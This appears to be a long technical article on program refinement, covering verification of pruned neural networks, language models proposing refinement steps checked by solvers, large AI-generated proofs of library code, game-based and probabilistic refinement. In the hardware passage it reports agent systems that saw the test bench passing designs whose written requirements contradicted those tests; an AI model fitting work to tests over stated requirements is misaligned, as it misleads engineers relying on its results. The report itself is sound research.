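Teuber and colleagues note that proving ε-equivalence is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. They gave their tool, VeryDiff, two minutes per question. In one test, they compared 45 aircraft collision-avoidance networks, which had hidden layers of 50 nodes, with versions missing 5 to 30% of those nodes, and allowed the outputs to differ by up to 0.05. Of 306 questions, VeryDiff proved equivalence in 150 and found a counterexample in 153, so pruning broke the tolerance about half the time.

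The researchers removed 5% of the nodes from a network that reads handwritten digits, which had two hidden layers of 100 nodes, and allowed a difference of 1.0. VeryDiff proved 352 of 701 questions, refuted 62 and left 287 open. The best general-purpose verifier proved 175. For networks with up to three layers of 1,024 nodes, where the researchers checked only one output, VeryDiff proved 457 of 1,089 questions. Each proof covers only a small region around one reference image, allowing either slight changes to every pixel or free changes to between 15 and 24 pixels.

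Li, Song and Li (2026) argue in *SimCert* that a guarantee for every input is often too strict, because one rare exception is enough to reject a good compressed network. They instead require the two networks' outputs to be close for a chosen share of the inputs in a region, such as 99.99%. To compare a pruned network with the original layer by layer, they replace each removed node with a dummy that always outputs zero. Their largest test used an image classifier with five layers of 2,048 nodes and varied 30 randomly chosen pixels. The table shows how much those pixels' values, on a scale from 0 to 1, could change before the proof failed.

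| Share pruned | Allowed difference ε | Range, all inputs | Range, 99.99% of inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.015 | 0.460 | 0.500 |
| 5% | 0.075 | 0.310 | 0.372 |
| 10% | 0.1 | 0.299 | 0.350 |
| 15% | 0.12 | 0.368 | 0.439 |

Li and colleagues allowed a larger difference for heavier pruning, so the last row is not better evidence than the one above it. Leaving out 0.01% of the inputs extends the range by 9 to 20%. That 0.01% is a share of the volume of the input space, not of the inputs a vehicle meets on the road, so the excluded inputs could all fall in one common situation. If they were instead spread evenly over the decisions of a vehicle that makes ten a second, one would come up about every 17 minutes. Li and colleagues cover only feed-forward networks and leave transformers, the architecture of today's language models, to future work.

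These proofs also treat arithmetic as exact, while computers round. According to Teuber and colleagues, none of the available equivalence tools came with a principled argument that its proofs stay valid under rounding, so the team left quantised networks out of its tests.

Where a real specification exists, such as the stopping rule, engineers can apply the acceptance rule to the new network instead, and they may be able to reuse parts of the original network's proof. *MUC-G4* (2025) reuses small sets of conditions that cannot all be true together. Most of these sets remained valid after quantisation. Pruning left the two networks' nodes less similar than quantisation did, and the search for a new proof took longer.

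## How much of the proof work can be automated?

Refinement by hand stayed rare mainly because it was slow. The usual example is seL4, a small operating-system kernel whose developers proved that its C code refines an abstract specification. Kleppmann's *Prediction* (2025) reports that, as of 2009, the kernel had 8,700 lines of C and its proof took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines in the proof assistant Isabelle. That is half a person-day and 23 lines of proof for every line of code. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) reports that the proofs for CompCert, the C compiler that Leroy described, are eight times as long as the compiler.

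Kleppmann guesses that only a few hundred people in the world know how to write such proofs. He adds that for most software, the bugs cost less than the proofs that would have prevented them, and that users pay for the bugs.

A derivation involves both inventing and checking. For the speed controller P, the developer had to think of the invariant, the variant and the assignment v := v + 1, and then prove provisos such as s − (v + 1) < s − v. Solvers, which prove logical and arithmetical formulas automatically, have done much of the checking for years. The programming language Dafny uses a solver to prove most conditions of this kind without the user's help. Its users often still have to write the invariants and variants, which most software developers have never learned to do, though language models can now propose them.

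### A model proposes and a checker decides

Suppose a developer asks a model to speed up P, which needs 20 rounds to reach 20 m/s at 40 metres. The model proposes v := v + 2 as the body of the loop. The proviso requires (v + 2)² ≤ s, and the solver finds a counterexample. With s = 400 and v = 19 the loop's test is true, because 20² is 400, but the new speed would be 21, whose square is 441. The checker rejects the step and sends these numbers back. The model then proposes two cases:

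if (v + 5)² ≤ s then v := v + 5 else v := v + 1

The solver proves the provisos for both branches, and the loop now reaches 20 in four rounds.

The checker tests each proposed step in the same way, whatever its source. A model that is wrong nine times out of ten would waste time, but the finished program would still be correct because only proved steps enter it.

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *The Fusion of Large Language Models and Formal Methods*, named program refinement as one place to combine large language models with formal methods. Cai and colleagues (2025) then built such a system, Refine4LLM, which they described in *Automated Program Refinement*. It starts from a formal specification, uses refinement laws to prompt a code model for the missing pieces, and verifies each piece against the conditions the laws impose. It also builds new laws from existing ones. On refinement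 and code-generation benchmarks, it produced more robust code than the systems they compared it with and shortened the time spent on refinement and verification.

Li, Mandell and Pan (2026), in *Formally-Verifiable and Human-Interpretable RTL Generation with LLM-Guided Stepwise Refinement*, did the same for digital circuits. Circuits need a different kind of specification, because a chip may run indefinitely and has no final state to describe. Their version of Morgan's statement is

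w : [pre, dur, post] | env

where dur must hold the whole time the circuit runs, and env is what the design may assume about its surroundings. They wrote 26 laws for such statements. Each law is a template with blanks, for instance for an invariant or a new value. The model fills in the blanks, Dafny proves the provisos, and a separate program then changes the design. The model never edits the design itself.

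The running example is a circuit with two registers, a and b, that must find the greatest common divisor of their starting values. The dur condition is that the greatest common divisor of a and b never changes. The model chose an invariant and then proposed that a + b should fall in every clock cycle, so that the circuit makes progress. Dafny found that this fails when a = b. Their common value is then already the answer, and the new values must both be positive multiples of it, so their sum cannot be smaller. The model had specified a step that no circuit can carry out, which Morgan calls a miracle. The system backtracked, and the model split the task into three cases. If either register is larger, the circuit subtracts the smaller from it, and if they are equal, it does nothing.

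The researchers tested the system on 236 design problems from three public benchmarks. Each problem comes with a test bench, which simulates a design and checks its outputs. They audited the problems and found 26 defective. The table shows how many designs passed the test bench with Gemini 4 Argon as the model. MAGE and ACE-RTL are agent systems that revise a design after each failed test.

| Method | Sees the test bench? | Sound problems passed (of 210) | Defective problems passed (of 26) |
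|---|---|---|---|
| Single request to the model | no | 200 | 11 |
| MAGE | no | 202 | 11 |
| Stepwise refinement | no | 201 | 7 |
| MAGE | yes | 210 | 23 |
| ACE-RTL | yes | 210 | 21 |
| Stepwise refinement, with requirements rewritten to match the test bench | yes | 204 | 18 |

Refinement did not raise the pass rate on sound problems, but it adds a proof, which is stronger evidence than passing tests. Li and colleagues cite an earlier finding that 44.2% of the model-written designs that passed every test bench in one of these benchmarks failed formal verification. The difference is clearest in nine of the defective problems, where the written requirements contradicted the test bench. The refined designs followed the requirements and passed none of the nine, while both agent systems, which could see the test bench, passed eight.

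Checking with Dafny took only 13% of the combined model and solver time with this model, and 4% with a smaller one. The model used 2.6 million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write), against 0.2 million for single requests. Without eleven further laws, each a ready-made combination of the basic ones, the derivations needed 2.1 times as many steps and 5.1 times as much Dafny time.

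In one of their experiments, they asked the model to list what each contract left open and to produce five different designs. On the ambiguous problems, at least two of the five behaved differently from each other, although all five provably met the contract. The acceptance rule would therefore let an engineer swap one for another, even if this changed the circuit's behaviour. However, these were new designs for small exercises, and no other circuit relied on them.

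### Existing code and replacements

The largest proofs of late 2026 concern code that people already use. Verifying existing code P means proving S ⊑ P, and accepting a replacement P′ means proving S ⊑ P′. Any S that P satisfies, however weak, gives a true theorem about P, but accepting P′ requires an S that covers what callers need and still leaves room for the change.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which the model Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs run to 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). They average about 750,000 lines for each of 239 entry points, which are small programs that feed arbitrary input to a library so that automatic testing can look for crashes.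 Claude proved that each program exits normally on the specified inputs, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. The project also uncovered bugs that had gone undetected for years.

According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the main limits are that the proofs cover only inputs smaller than 64 megabytes and assume a mathematical model of Linux on RISC-V processors. Most people run these libraries on other processors and with a different version of the standard C library.

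For the speed controller, the equivalent property would be

NoCrash = v : [true, true]

which requires the controller to finish and allows any speed. P refines it, but so does v := 50, which needs 250 metres to stop. As an acceptance rule, then, the absence of crashes would let through nearly any change that callers might notice. Assertions can make the rule stricter. If a test of the controller ended with the assertion v² ≤ s, a proof that the assertion never fails would establish S for every input that the test covers. How much a no-crash proof tells us about a replacement depends on which assertions the authors of the tests happened to write.

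Google DeepMind proved stronger properties of libsignal, the library that encrypts messages in the Signal app. They include forward secrecy, which means that stealing today's keys does not reveal earlier messages, and post-compromise security, which means that a conversation can become private again after its keys are stolen. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, in which one agent writes specifications under human guidance and other agents search for proofs. The system accepts a proof only if the small core of the proof assistant Lean has checked it against the approved specification. The agents produced about 6.5 million lines of proof.

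People still have to trust about 26,000 lines of specifications and definitions of what each machine instruction does. That is 0.4% of the size of the proof, but three times the length of seL4's C code. The proof covers a test program for one-to-one sessions and messages, not the whole library (EconoTimes, *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness*, 2026). Crashes, memory leaks and the Signal app itself were outside its scope (Ganglani, *DeepMind AlphaProof Code*, 2026).

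Security properties of this kind limit what an attacker can learn but leave much else open, such as speed, so a rewritten library could behave differently and still satisfy them. According to Schock (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, a German news article, the researchers also put two old bugs back into a copy of the library, and each time the system proved the altered version insecure. These tests apply the acceptance rule to two changes for the worse. The positive result was for unmodified code, so the researchers did not show the system accepting a deliberate improvement.

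Both projects verified machine code, so the compiler does not have to be trusted. Other software around a proof can still have bugs. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes a memory error in the software that runs Lean programs, found while testing a verified compression program.

A proof about machine code covers one compiled file, so a change to the source or the compiler can require a new proof. The security firm Zellic ran into this problem when it verified a program for x86, the processor type in most PCs. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes two versions of a standard function that compares strings of text. One has 14 instructions and 4 branches, and the other, which uses special features of recent processors, has 316 instructions and 45 jumps. A caller who relies only on the function's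 specification can use either, but a proof about one version's instructions is of little use for the other. The specification carries over, and so does the model of the processor if it stays the same. Everything else must be proved again, which would take too long at half a person-day per line.

Some teams already work this way when they replace code. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes turning a published standard into a formal specification and proving that production code meets it. According to slides from Lean (2026), engineers rewrite such code for particular processors and the "proofs adapt to rewrites". One of the verified algorithms is SHA-3, which computes a short fingerprint of a file. Its standard defines one correct output for each input, so a rewrite that meets the standard can change the speed but not the result.

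### Is the specification now the main cost?

Kleppmann predicted in December 2025 that once proofs became automatic, the hard part would be defining the specification correctly. There is good evidence that proofs now take less work. Philipp (2026), in *The Prover Is the Judge*, had AI agents write and verify security software, and estimates that supervising them took 20 to 40 times less effort than comparable verification by hand. At that rate, seL4's 20 person-years would fall to between half a person-year and one. The comparison favours the agents, though, because for most components Philipp proved only the absence of run-time errors, which is much less than the seL4 team proved. He also needed tests and human review to deal with some defects that the prover could not detect.

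*Verifying the Rust Standard Library* reports that 11,970 automatically generated checks passed a verifier that looks for generic faults, while only 989 functions were verified against contracts describing what each function should do. Checking for generic faults requires no new specification, so the gap fits Kleppmann's prediction. But contracts are also harder to prove, and the figures don't show how much each cause contributes to the gap.

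Models now write specifications too. In the hardware system, a model drafts the contract, and Dafny checks that its clauses are consistent and that every output is constrained. A model then compares an English translation of the contract with the original request. Engineers still have to confirm that the contract means what they want. According to Ganglani, human experts reviewed every specification for Signal before the proof work began. The work left to people is therefore mostly deciding what to require and reading the resulting specifications. Deciding what to require can be difficult. Of the 236 hardware problems, most of them small, 17 had requirements that were ambiguous or contradicted the problem's own tests.

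Replacements that change behaviour take the most work. A model cannot recover the specification S from the old code P, because P satisfies many specifications. The proof for a replacement may now take hours of machine time, but someone who knows the callers still has to specify which behaviour is allowed to change.

Asking for designs that differ as much as possible, as the hardware team did, can help with this. Given only S, a model might offer controllers that pick 20, 19, 7 and 0 m/s at 40 metres, and the checker would accept all four. The developer would see that S permits a vehicle that never moves, and would have to decide whether that is acceptable.

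## Can refinement describe choosing well in pursuit of a goal?

A controller can obey the stopping rule and still choose badly, for example by never moving. The proofs so far have treated the choice among safe speeds as demonic. A component that pursues a goal can use the same freedom to pick the option that achieves it. The calculus describes this with angelic choice, which Back and von Wright used to extend the theory from programs to games.

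### Contracts between two sides

Back and von Wright treat a program as a contract that sets out what several agents may do and in what order. The agents may be people, computers or parts of one computer system, as long as each can make choices. One of them is "our" agent, whose goals we want to further. Its allies count as part of it, and all the remaining agents count as one other agent. They call our agent the angel and the other the demon, because a guarantee has to hold even if the other agent makes the worst choices for us.

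An angelic choice, written ⊔, achieves a goal if at least one of its branches does:

wp.(S ⊔ T).q = wp.S.q ∨ wp.T.q

Here ∨ means "or", where the rule for demonic choice has "and". Suppose the controller has two settings, 10 and 18 m/s. If somebody else picks the setting, we can be sure of stopping only with the 32.4 metres that the higher speed needs. If our controller picks it, 10 metres are enough:

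wp.(v := 10 ⊓ v := 18).(v² ≤ 10d) = (d ≥ 32.4)

wp.(v := 10 ⊔ v := 18).(v² ≤ 10d) = (d ≥ 10)

The angel knows the goal before it chooses, so the second program can achieve v = 10 and can also achieve v = 18, although no single run does both. If a program has only demonic choice and guarantees each of two results, it guarantees both together. With angelic choice, the weakest precondition describes which goals our agent could achieve, each considered separately.

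Many contracts contain both kinds of choice. In one of Back and von Wright's examples, a user picks a number and a precision, and a square-root package can return any answer whose square is within that precision of the number. For the user, the first choice is angelic and the second is demonic. The reverse is true for the programmer who writes the package, who must handle any number the user might enter.

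The order of the choices matters too. Suppose that traffic sets the free distance to 15 or 40 metres, and that the goal is to drive at 18 m/s if the vehicle can stop from that speed and at 10 m/s otherwise. If traffic moves first,

(d := 15 ⊓ d := 40) ; (v := 10 ⊔ v := 18)

the controller can always reach the goal, by picking 10 at 15 metres and 18 at 40. If the controller has to commit itself first, it cannot be sure of the goal, because each speed is wrong for one of the distances.

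A strategy is a rule that fixes the angel's move whenever it has to choose. It is a winning strategy if every play that follows it ends with the goal achieved or with the demon unable to move. Back and von Wright proved that the angel has a winning strategy for a goal q from a given state exactly when that state belongs to the weakest precondition for q. They build the strategy from strategies for the parts of the program. For S ⊔ T, the angel needs a winning strategy for one branch, and moves to that branch. For S ⊓ T, it needs one for each branch. Those two strategies may give different moves at the same later position, but then both win from there, so the angel can follow either. For S ; T, the angel plays S aiming for a state from which it can win T.

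### More options for us, fewer for others

The definition of refinement stays the same, but it now has a meaning in games. A contract T refines S if, for every goal and every starting state, the angel can win T whenever it can win S. Removing demonic options is one way to get there, and the earlier derivations used it whenever they strengthened a postcondition. The other way is to add angelic options, since an "or" with one more branch is at least as easy to satisfy:

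v := 10 ⊑ v := 10 ⊔ v := 18

Removing an angelic option moves a program down the refinement order. For example, a controller with 40 metres free can no longer achieve v ≥ 15 if it loses the 18 m/s setting.

Adding an option refines a contract even when the option is bad. The contract v := 10 ⊔ v := 50 also refines v := 10, although the vehicle needs 250 metres to stop from 50 m/s. The angel ignores the new setting whenever it would do harm, so adding it cannot make the contract worse. This is reasonable when describing what is possible, but a real controller may pick the extra setting by mistake. A safety engineer could sensibly remove the 50 m/s setting, but doing so would move the contract down the refinement order.

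### Proving that a player can win

Nim shows how the calculus finds a good choice. In the version that Back and von Wright analyse, two players take turns to remove one or two matches from a pile, and whoever takes the last match loses. They write the game as an endless loop, where x is the number of matches left:

1. If x = 0, Player has won.
2. Player takes one or two matches.
3. If x = 0, Player has lost.
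4. Opponent takes one or two matches.

Player's move is angelic and Opponent's is demonic. Player can force a win exactly when the loop is certain to achieve the postcondition "false". No final state satisfies "false", so the loop can achieve it only by leaving Opponent with no move. In an ordinary derivation this would be a miracle, which no program can carry out, but in a game it means that Opponent has lost. An endless game would not count as a win, because total correctness treats endless running as a failure.

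The proof rule adapts the loop law, which the same researchers had already applied to games in *Games and Winning Strategies* (1995). Like that law, it needs an invariant and a variant, but in each round Player needs only some move after which the invariant holds again and the variant has fallen, whatever Opponent does. The loop must also never exit while the invariant holds, and here it never exits at all.

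For nim, the variant is x and the invariant is x mod 3 ≠ 1, meaning that x does not leave remainder 1 when divided by 3. The calculation runs backwards through the round, starting with Opponent's move. If Player leaves 5 matches, Opponent can take one and leave 4, and if Player leaves 3, Opponent can take two and leave 1. Both results break the invariant. If Player leaves 4, Opponent has to leave 3 or 2, and the invariant holds for both. In general, Player has to leave a number with remainder 1.

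The rest of the calculation works out when Player can do so. Player takes two matches when the remainder is 0 and one when it is 2. By the invariant, x has one of these remainders, so Player always has a suitable move unless x is 0, in which case Player has already won. From 6 matches, for example, Player leaves 4. Opponent then leaves 3 or 2, Player leaves 1, and Opponent has to take it.

### Keeping only the winning moves

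The proof shows that an angel would win from 6 matches. A program that plays the game needs a rule for picking the move, and the obvious way to get one is to delete the losing moves. In the new game, Player may take only a number of matches that leaves remainder 1.

This is not a refinement of the game. From 6 matches, the old Player could leave 5 if that was the goal, but the new Player cannot. Mamouras (2016) explains in *Synthesis of Strategies Using the Hoare Logic of Angelic and Demonic Nondeterminism* that refinement adds options for the angel or removes options from the demon, whereas anyone looking for a strategy must take the rules of the game as given and can do neither.

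Back and von Wright therefore justify the deletion with a separate lemma, which has three conditions:

- Every move that remains was legal in the old game.
- Wherever the invariant holds and the game is not over, at least one move remains.
- After any remaining move, whatever Opponent does, the invariant holds again and the variant has fallen.

If all three hold, Player can still win the reduced game, and the same invariant and variant prove it. The first condition means Opponent loses nothing by the change. The second rules out a player with no moves, who would trivially satisfy the third.

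The third condition does most of the work, because it covers *any* remaining move where the original proof needed only *some* move. It treats Player's own choice as demonic. After the deletion nobody has to choose well any more, and the moves that remain form an ordinary specification, which in Morgan's notation is

x : [x > 0 ∧ x mod 3 ≠ 1, x₀ − 2 ≤ x < x₀ ∧ x > 0 ∧ x mod 3 = 1]

A programmer can refine this by the usual laws into "take two if the remainder is 0 and one if it is 2".

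The same lemma explains where a rule like the stopping rule could come from. Suppose a controller may set any speed from 0 to 50 m/s, as an angelic choice, and the goal is v² ≤ s, where s is ten times the free distance. The invariant is simply "true", since a single move settles the matter. Now delete every speed that misses the goal. The remaining speeds were legal before, at least one remains because 0 always qualifies, and each of them achieves the goal. What is left is the specification S with a cap at 50. Removing more speeds from S is then an ordinary refinement, because the choice no longer affects whether the vehicle can stop. (Engineers can also enforce such a set while a component runs, by blocking every move outside it.)

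Other methods obtain the strategy directly from the proof. Mamouras works with Hoare logic, a system of rules for proving that a program leads from a precondition to a postcondition, and adds notes to each rule that record which way the angel should choose. A finished proof contains the program text of a winning strategy. If a winning strategy exists, so does a proof using these rules. He demonstrates the method on a small temperature controller. Unlike the nim proof, his logic uses partial correctness, so the angel also wins if the program runs for ever.

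### Positions that are already lost

The specification extracted from nim covers only the positions from which Player can force a win. With 4 matches left and Player to move, the first version of the program gives up. Back and von Wright accept this against a perfect opponent, but a real opponent may make a mistake, so they add a second case. Player still makes the winning move if the invariant holds, and otherwise makes any legal move. The new program refines the old one because it covers more starting states.

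A developer can then refine "any legal move" into "always take one" or "always take two", but neither of these refines the other. The table shows how each choice turns out with 4 matches left, if Player uses the winning strategy whenever it becomes available.

| Opponent's habit | Player takes one, leaving 3 | Player takes two, leaving 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Always takes one | Player wins | Player loses |
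| Always takes two | Player loses | Player wins |
| Plays perfectly | Player loses | Player loses |
| Picks at random | Player wins half the time | Player wins half the time |

Which move is better depends on how often Opponent makes each of its possible moves, but the contract only lists them. Back and von Wright suggest choosing at random, since that makes it hard for an opponent to work out the strategy, but they offer this as advice, without proving it. Ranking the heuristics would require an assumption about the opponent and a numerical goal instead of a true-or-false one, as in the versions of angelic and demonic choice that use expected values.

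Back and von Wright refine Opponent's moves in the same way, so that Opponent leaves remainder 1 whenever possible. This removes demonic options, so by definition the game against an expert opponent refines the game against one who might blunder. Player loses no guarantee, because every guarantee already had to hold against expert play. The result is still odd, because with 4 matches left anyone would rather face the opponent who might blunder, and the refinement order does not reflect this preference.

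### Components that keep running

A game of Nim ends after a few moves, but a speed controller may react to signals for years. Rajeev Alur, Thomas Henzinger, Orna Kupferman and Moshe Vardi extended refinement to such systems in *Alternating refinement relations* (1998). They model each step as combining a move by every component, and ask whether a new component can replace an old one without constraining the others.

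Janssen, Vaandrager and Tretmans (2019), in *Relating Alternating Relations for Conformance and Refinement*, describe the test as a game of its own, in which a challenger tries to show that the new system is not a refinement and a defender tries to show that it is. Each round has four moves:

1. The challenger picks a move for the component in the new system.
2. The defender picks a matching move for the component in the old system.
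3. The challenger picks a move for the surroundings in the old system.
4. The defender picks a matching move for the surroundings in the new system.

In the version called alternating simulation, the two systems must look the same from outside after each round, and play continues from there. The new system refines the old one if the defender can always answer. The first two moves in a round ensure that the new component does only what the old one might have done, and the other two ensure that its surroundings can still make every move they could make before.

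Suppose the old controller may choose any safe speed up to 20 m/s and responds to a stop button. A new version that never exceeds 15 m/s passes the test, but one that ignores the button or sometimes picks 25 m/s fails. For systems with inputs and outputs, Janssen and colleagues say the new version may produce fewer outputs and may accept inputs that the old one refused. These are the two ordinary ways of refining a specification, applied at every step.

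Here, unlike in the nim result, reducing a component's own moves does count as refinement, because the two orders protect different sides. Back and von Wright's games treat the player as the angel, so the player must not lose options. Alternating refinement, used in this way, protects the surroundings and leaves the component free to give up options. A nim player who makes only winning moves therefore refines one who may make any legal move, but so does a player who always takes one match and loses from 6 against a good opponent. The test establishes that a new component fits in where the old one did, but not that it can still reach its own goal, unless the specification already excludes the losing moves.

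For finite models, a computer can check alternating simulation in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. A related test that compares whole histories can take exponential time. *Faster Algorithms for Alternating Refinement Relations* (Chatterjee, Chaubal and Kamath, 2012) reduced the time for the simulation test from the order of (n·m)² to m², where n is the number of states and m the number of transitions. For 1,000 states and 10,000 transitions, that is a drop from about 10¹⁴ steps to 10⁸. Janssen and colleagues found both tests too strict for components that outsiders can only observe, because the tests reject some replacements that no realistic experiment would distinguish from the original. They propose a looser relation that agrees with what a tester can see.

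### How far this models better decisions

These theories describe one kind of better decision exactly. If a player sometimes lost with 6 matches remaining and now always leaves 4, a proof can show that the new strategy wins against every opponent. A proof can also show that a rule change lets a player win from more positions. Many improvements in decision-making fit neither case.

The goal has to be fixed before the analysis starts, and it is either achieved or not. If a passenger also cares about a smooth ride, somebody has to specify how smooth the ride must be. Until then, the calculus cannot rank a controller that gives up a little comfort for a little speed. It also cannot be used to decide that a goal was the wrong one.

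The angel also chooses perfectly and without effort. This hardly matters in nim, because a remainder is easy to compute, but it matters a great deal in general. Mamouras proved that deciding whether the angel can meet a goal is complete for exponential time, even in his simplified language, so the work can grow exponentially with the length of the program. A player with limited time has to settle for a strategy that is good but not certain to win, and the theory only distinguishes strategies that are certain to win from those that are not.

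Learning does not appear in the contract either, because the rules of nim stay the same as a beginner improves. Without probabilities, the calculus also cannot capture the improvement by comparing the learner's programs. Suppose that with 6 matches left, a learner makes the winning move of leaving 4 in 60% of games, and in 95% after a month of practice. Both versions of the learner sometimes leave 5, so neither meets the specification that allows only winning moves. The calculus describes both by the same program, x := 4 ⊓ x := 5, so one can prove exactly the same things about each.

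## Can a refinement state how much better a change is?

The calculus needs probabilities to distinguish the nim beginner from the practised player. McIver and Morgan add them in *Abstraction, Refinement and Proof for Probabilistic Systems* by letting programs make random choices and by replacing true-or-false conditions with numbers. We can then prove how large an improvement is, as long as the specification contains the number.

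### From conditions to numbers

An expectation assigns each state a non-negative number, which McIver and Morgan call the state's "worth". A condition in square brackets stands for the expectation that is 1 where the condition is true and 0 elsewhere, so [v ≤ 20] is 1 at 18 m/s and 0 at 25 m/s. The speed v is also an expectation.

For a program S and an expectation f on final states, wp.S.f gives, for each starting state, the highest average of f that S guarantees from there. The rules for assignment and sequence stay as they were. Write (S @ p | T @ 1−p) for a program that runs S with probability p and T otherwise. The three kinds of choice then have these rules:

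- Probabilistic: wp.(S @ p | T @ 1−p).f = p · wp.S.f + (1−p) · wp.T.f
- Demonic: wp.(S ⊓ T).f = the smaller of wp.S.f and wp.T.f
- Angelic: wp.(S ⊔ T).f = the larger of wp.S.f and wp.T.f

When every value is 0 or 1, taking the smaller of two values is the same as "and" and taking the larger is the same as "or", so the earlier rules are special cases. A run that never ends counts as 0.

McIver and Morgan apply the rules to the Monty Hall game. A host hides a prize behind one of three curtains, and a contestant picks a curtain at random. The host opens another curtain that does not hide the prize, and the contestant may then switch to the remaining one. The host's choices are demonic. The calculation runs backwards from the expectation "the contestant has the prize". A contestant who switches wins exactly when the first pick was wrong, whichever curtain the host opened. Two of the three picks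 are wrong, so averaging over the picks gives 2/3. This average is the same for every hiding place, so the demon's minimum is also 2/3. The result for a contestant who stays is 1/3.

### Better on every expectation

The definition of refinement keeps its shape. Program T refines S when, from every starting state and for every expectation f,

wp.S.f ≤ wp.T.f

A fair coin refines a demonic choice between its two sides. If heads is worth 2 and tails is worth 6, the demonic choice guarantees only 2, while the coin gives an average of 4. In general, the demonic choice guarantees the smaller of the two values, and no average of them, weighted or not, is below that. A biased coin therefore refines the demonic choice too, so a developer may always settle an open choice at random.

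However, a coin that lands heads with probability 0.6 does not refine a fair one. The average of [heads] rises from 0.5 to 0.6, but the average of [tails] falls from 0.5 to 0.4. Switching in the Monty Hall game does not refine staying either, because a refinement cannot lower the probability guaranteed for any condition, including "the contestant loses", and switching lowers that one from 2/3 to 1/3. This extends the earlier result about programs without free choices. If a program always finishes and makes only random choices with exact probabilities, the only executable programs that refine it are equivalent to it.

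The same is true of the nim players with 6 matches left. The beginner is x := (4 @ 0.6 | 5 @ 0.4) and the practised player is x := (4 @ 0.95 | 5 @ 0.05). Practice raises the average of [x = 4] and lowers that of [x = 5], so it is not a refinement. To accept it as one, the specification has to leave room for improvement:

AtLeast(p) = (x := 4 @ p | (x := 4 ⊓ x := 5) @ 1−p)

This program makes the winning move with probability p and leaves the rest open. A player who leaves 4 with probability q refines it exactly when q is at least p. The expectation [x = 4] rules out any smaller q. When q is at least p, the player matches the share p and spreads the remaining 1−p over two values, whereas the demon would always take the smaller one. Both players therefore refine AtLeast(0.6), but only the practised one refines AtLeast(0.9). AtLeast(0.9) itself refines AtLeast(0.6), so a team can also raise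 its requirement by refinement.

McIver and Morgan use the same device for coins. No real coin is exactly fair, so nobody could implement a specification that demanded one. They instead specify a coin within a tolerance:

c := (heads @ 0.49 | tails @ 0.51) ⊓ c := (heads @ 0.51 | tails @ 0.49)

Any coin between the two extremes refines this. The tolerance is part of the specification, and a program still either refines it or does not. (Other researchers put the allowed error into the refinement relation.)

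### Why probabilities of conditions are not enough

It might seem simpler to compare programs only by how likely they are to satisfy each condition. McIver and Morgan note that this is too weak. Take these two controllers:

P = v := 10 ⊓ v := (0 @ ½ | 20 @ ½)

Q = v := (0 @ ½ | 10 @ ½)

For every condition on the speed, Q is at least as likely to satisfy it as P guarantees. Both programs guarantee v ≥ 10 with probability ½. For v = 10, P guarantees nothing, because the demon can pick the coin, while Q achieves it with probability ½. But P's average speed is 10 whichever branch the demon takes, and Q's is 5. Suppose the vehicle's chance of clearing a junction in time is v/20. That chance is ½ after P and ¼ after Q. A developer who checked only conditions would accept Q and make the larger program worse. Comparing all expectations rules this out, so developers can again replace a part without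 rechecking the whole.

McIver and Morgan's *Abstraction and refinement in probabilistic systems* gives a short proof for a program that picks one of N numbers with equal probability, using only fair coin flips. An inner loop picks a number below the next power of two, and an outer loop repeats this until the number is below N. For N = 5, the inner loop picks from 0 to 7 and the outer loop rejects 5, 6 and 7. The proof of the outer loop uses one fact about the inner loop, that each of the eight numbers comes up with probability at least 1/8. Any other code with this guarantee can replace the inner loop. The eight probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so each must be exactly 1/8 in the replacement too.

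### Uncertain brakes

Suppose the controller has 40 metres free, and the brakes deliver 5 m/s² with probability 0.9 and only 4 m/s² with probability 0.1, perhaps because the road is sometimes wet. Let b be the braking. The vehicle stops in time when v² ≤ 2·b·40, that is, v² ≤ 80b. Working backwards over the random choice of b gives

wp.(b := (5 @ 0.9 | 4 @ 0.1)).[v² ≤ 80b] = 0.9·[v² ≤ 400] + 0.1·[v² ≤ 320]

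The right-hand side is 1 for speeds up to about 17.9 m/s, 0.9 from there to 20, and 0 above 20. So a controller that picks 17 m/s stops in time with probability 1, and one that picks 18 m/s does so with probability 0.9. The table compares them on this and four other expectations.

| Expectation | v := 17 | v := 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle stops in time | 1 | 0.9 |
| Speed | 17 | 18 |
| Speed, counted as 0 if the vehicle fails to stop | 17 | 16.2 |
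| Speed, plus 5 if the vehicle stops | 22 | 22.5 |
| Speed, plus 20 if the vehicle stops | 37 | 36 |

Neither controller refines the other, because each is better on some expectation. A performance order uses only one row, and any single row ranks the two. The last two rows give different rankings because they assign different values to stopping. The ranking changes when the bonus for stopping is 10 m/s, since 18 gains 1 m/s and loses a tenth of the bonus. Anyone who ranks the controllers by one number has therefore chosen how much speed safety is worth, whether or not they meant to. The refinement order includes no such value and leaves the two controllers unranked.

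Both controllers can still be acceptable because both refine the earlier rule Stop, which allows any speed from 0 to 20 m/s at 40 metres. With these brakes, Stop guarantees stopping with probability 0.9. A team that requires certainty has to narrow the rule to speeds of at most 17.8 m/s, which allows 17 but not 18.

### Choosing after a brake test

Some improvements in decision-making are refinements in the full sense. Let the controller test the brakes before it chooses:

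b := (5 @ 0.9 | 4 @ 0.1) ; (v := 17 ⊔ v := 18)

A controller that tests the brakes before choosing a speed can pick 18 m/s when they are good and 17 m/s when they are weak. On the third row of the table it scores 0.9·18 + 0.1·17 = 17.9, while a controller that chooses before testing can score at most 17. The test therefore raises the best score on this measure by 0.9 m/s.

The version with the test does at least as well for every other expectation too. A controller that chooses first gets the larger of two averages, and one that chooses after the test gets the average of the larger values, which is never less. The version with the test therefore refines the version without it, and the difference between their values for any chosen expectation measures the improvement. A programmer still has to write the rule "18 if b = 5, otherwise 17".

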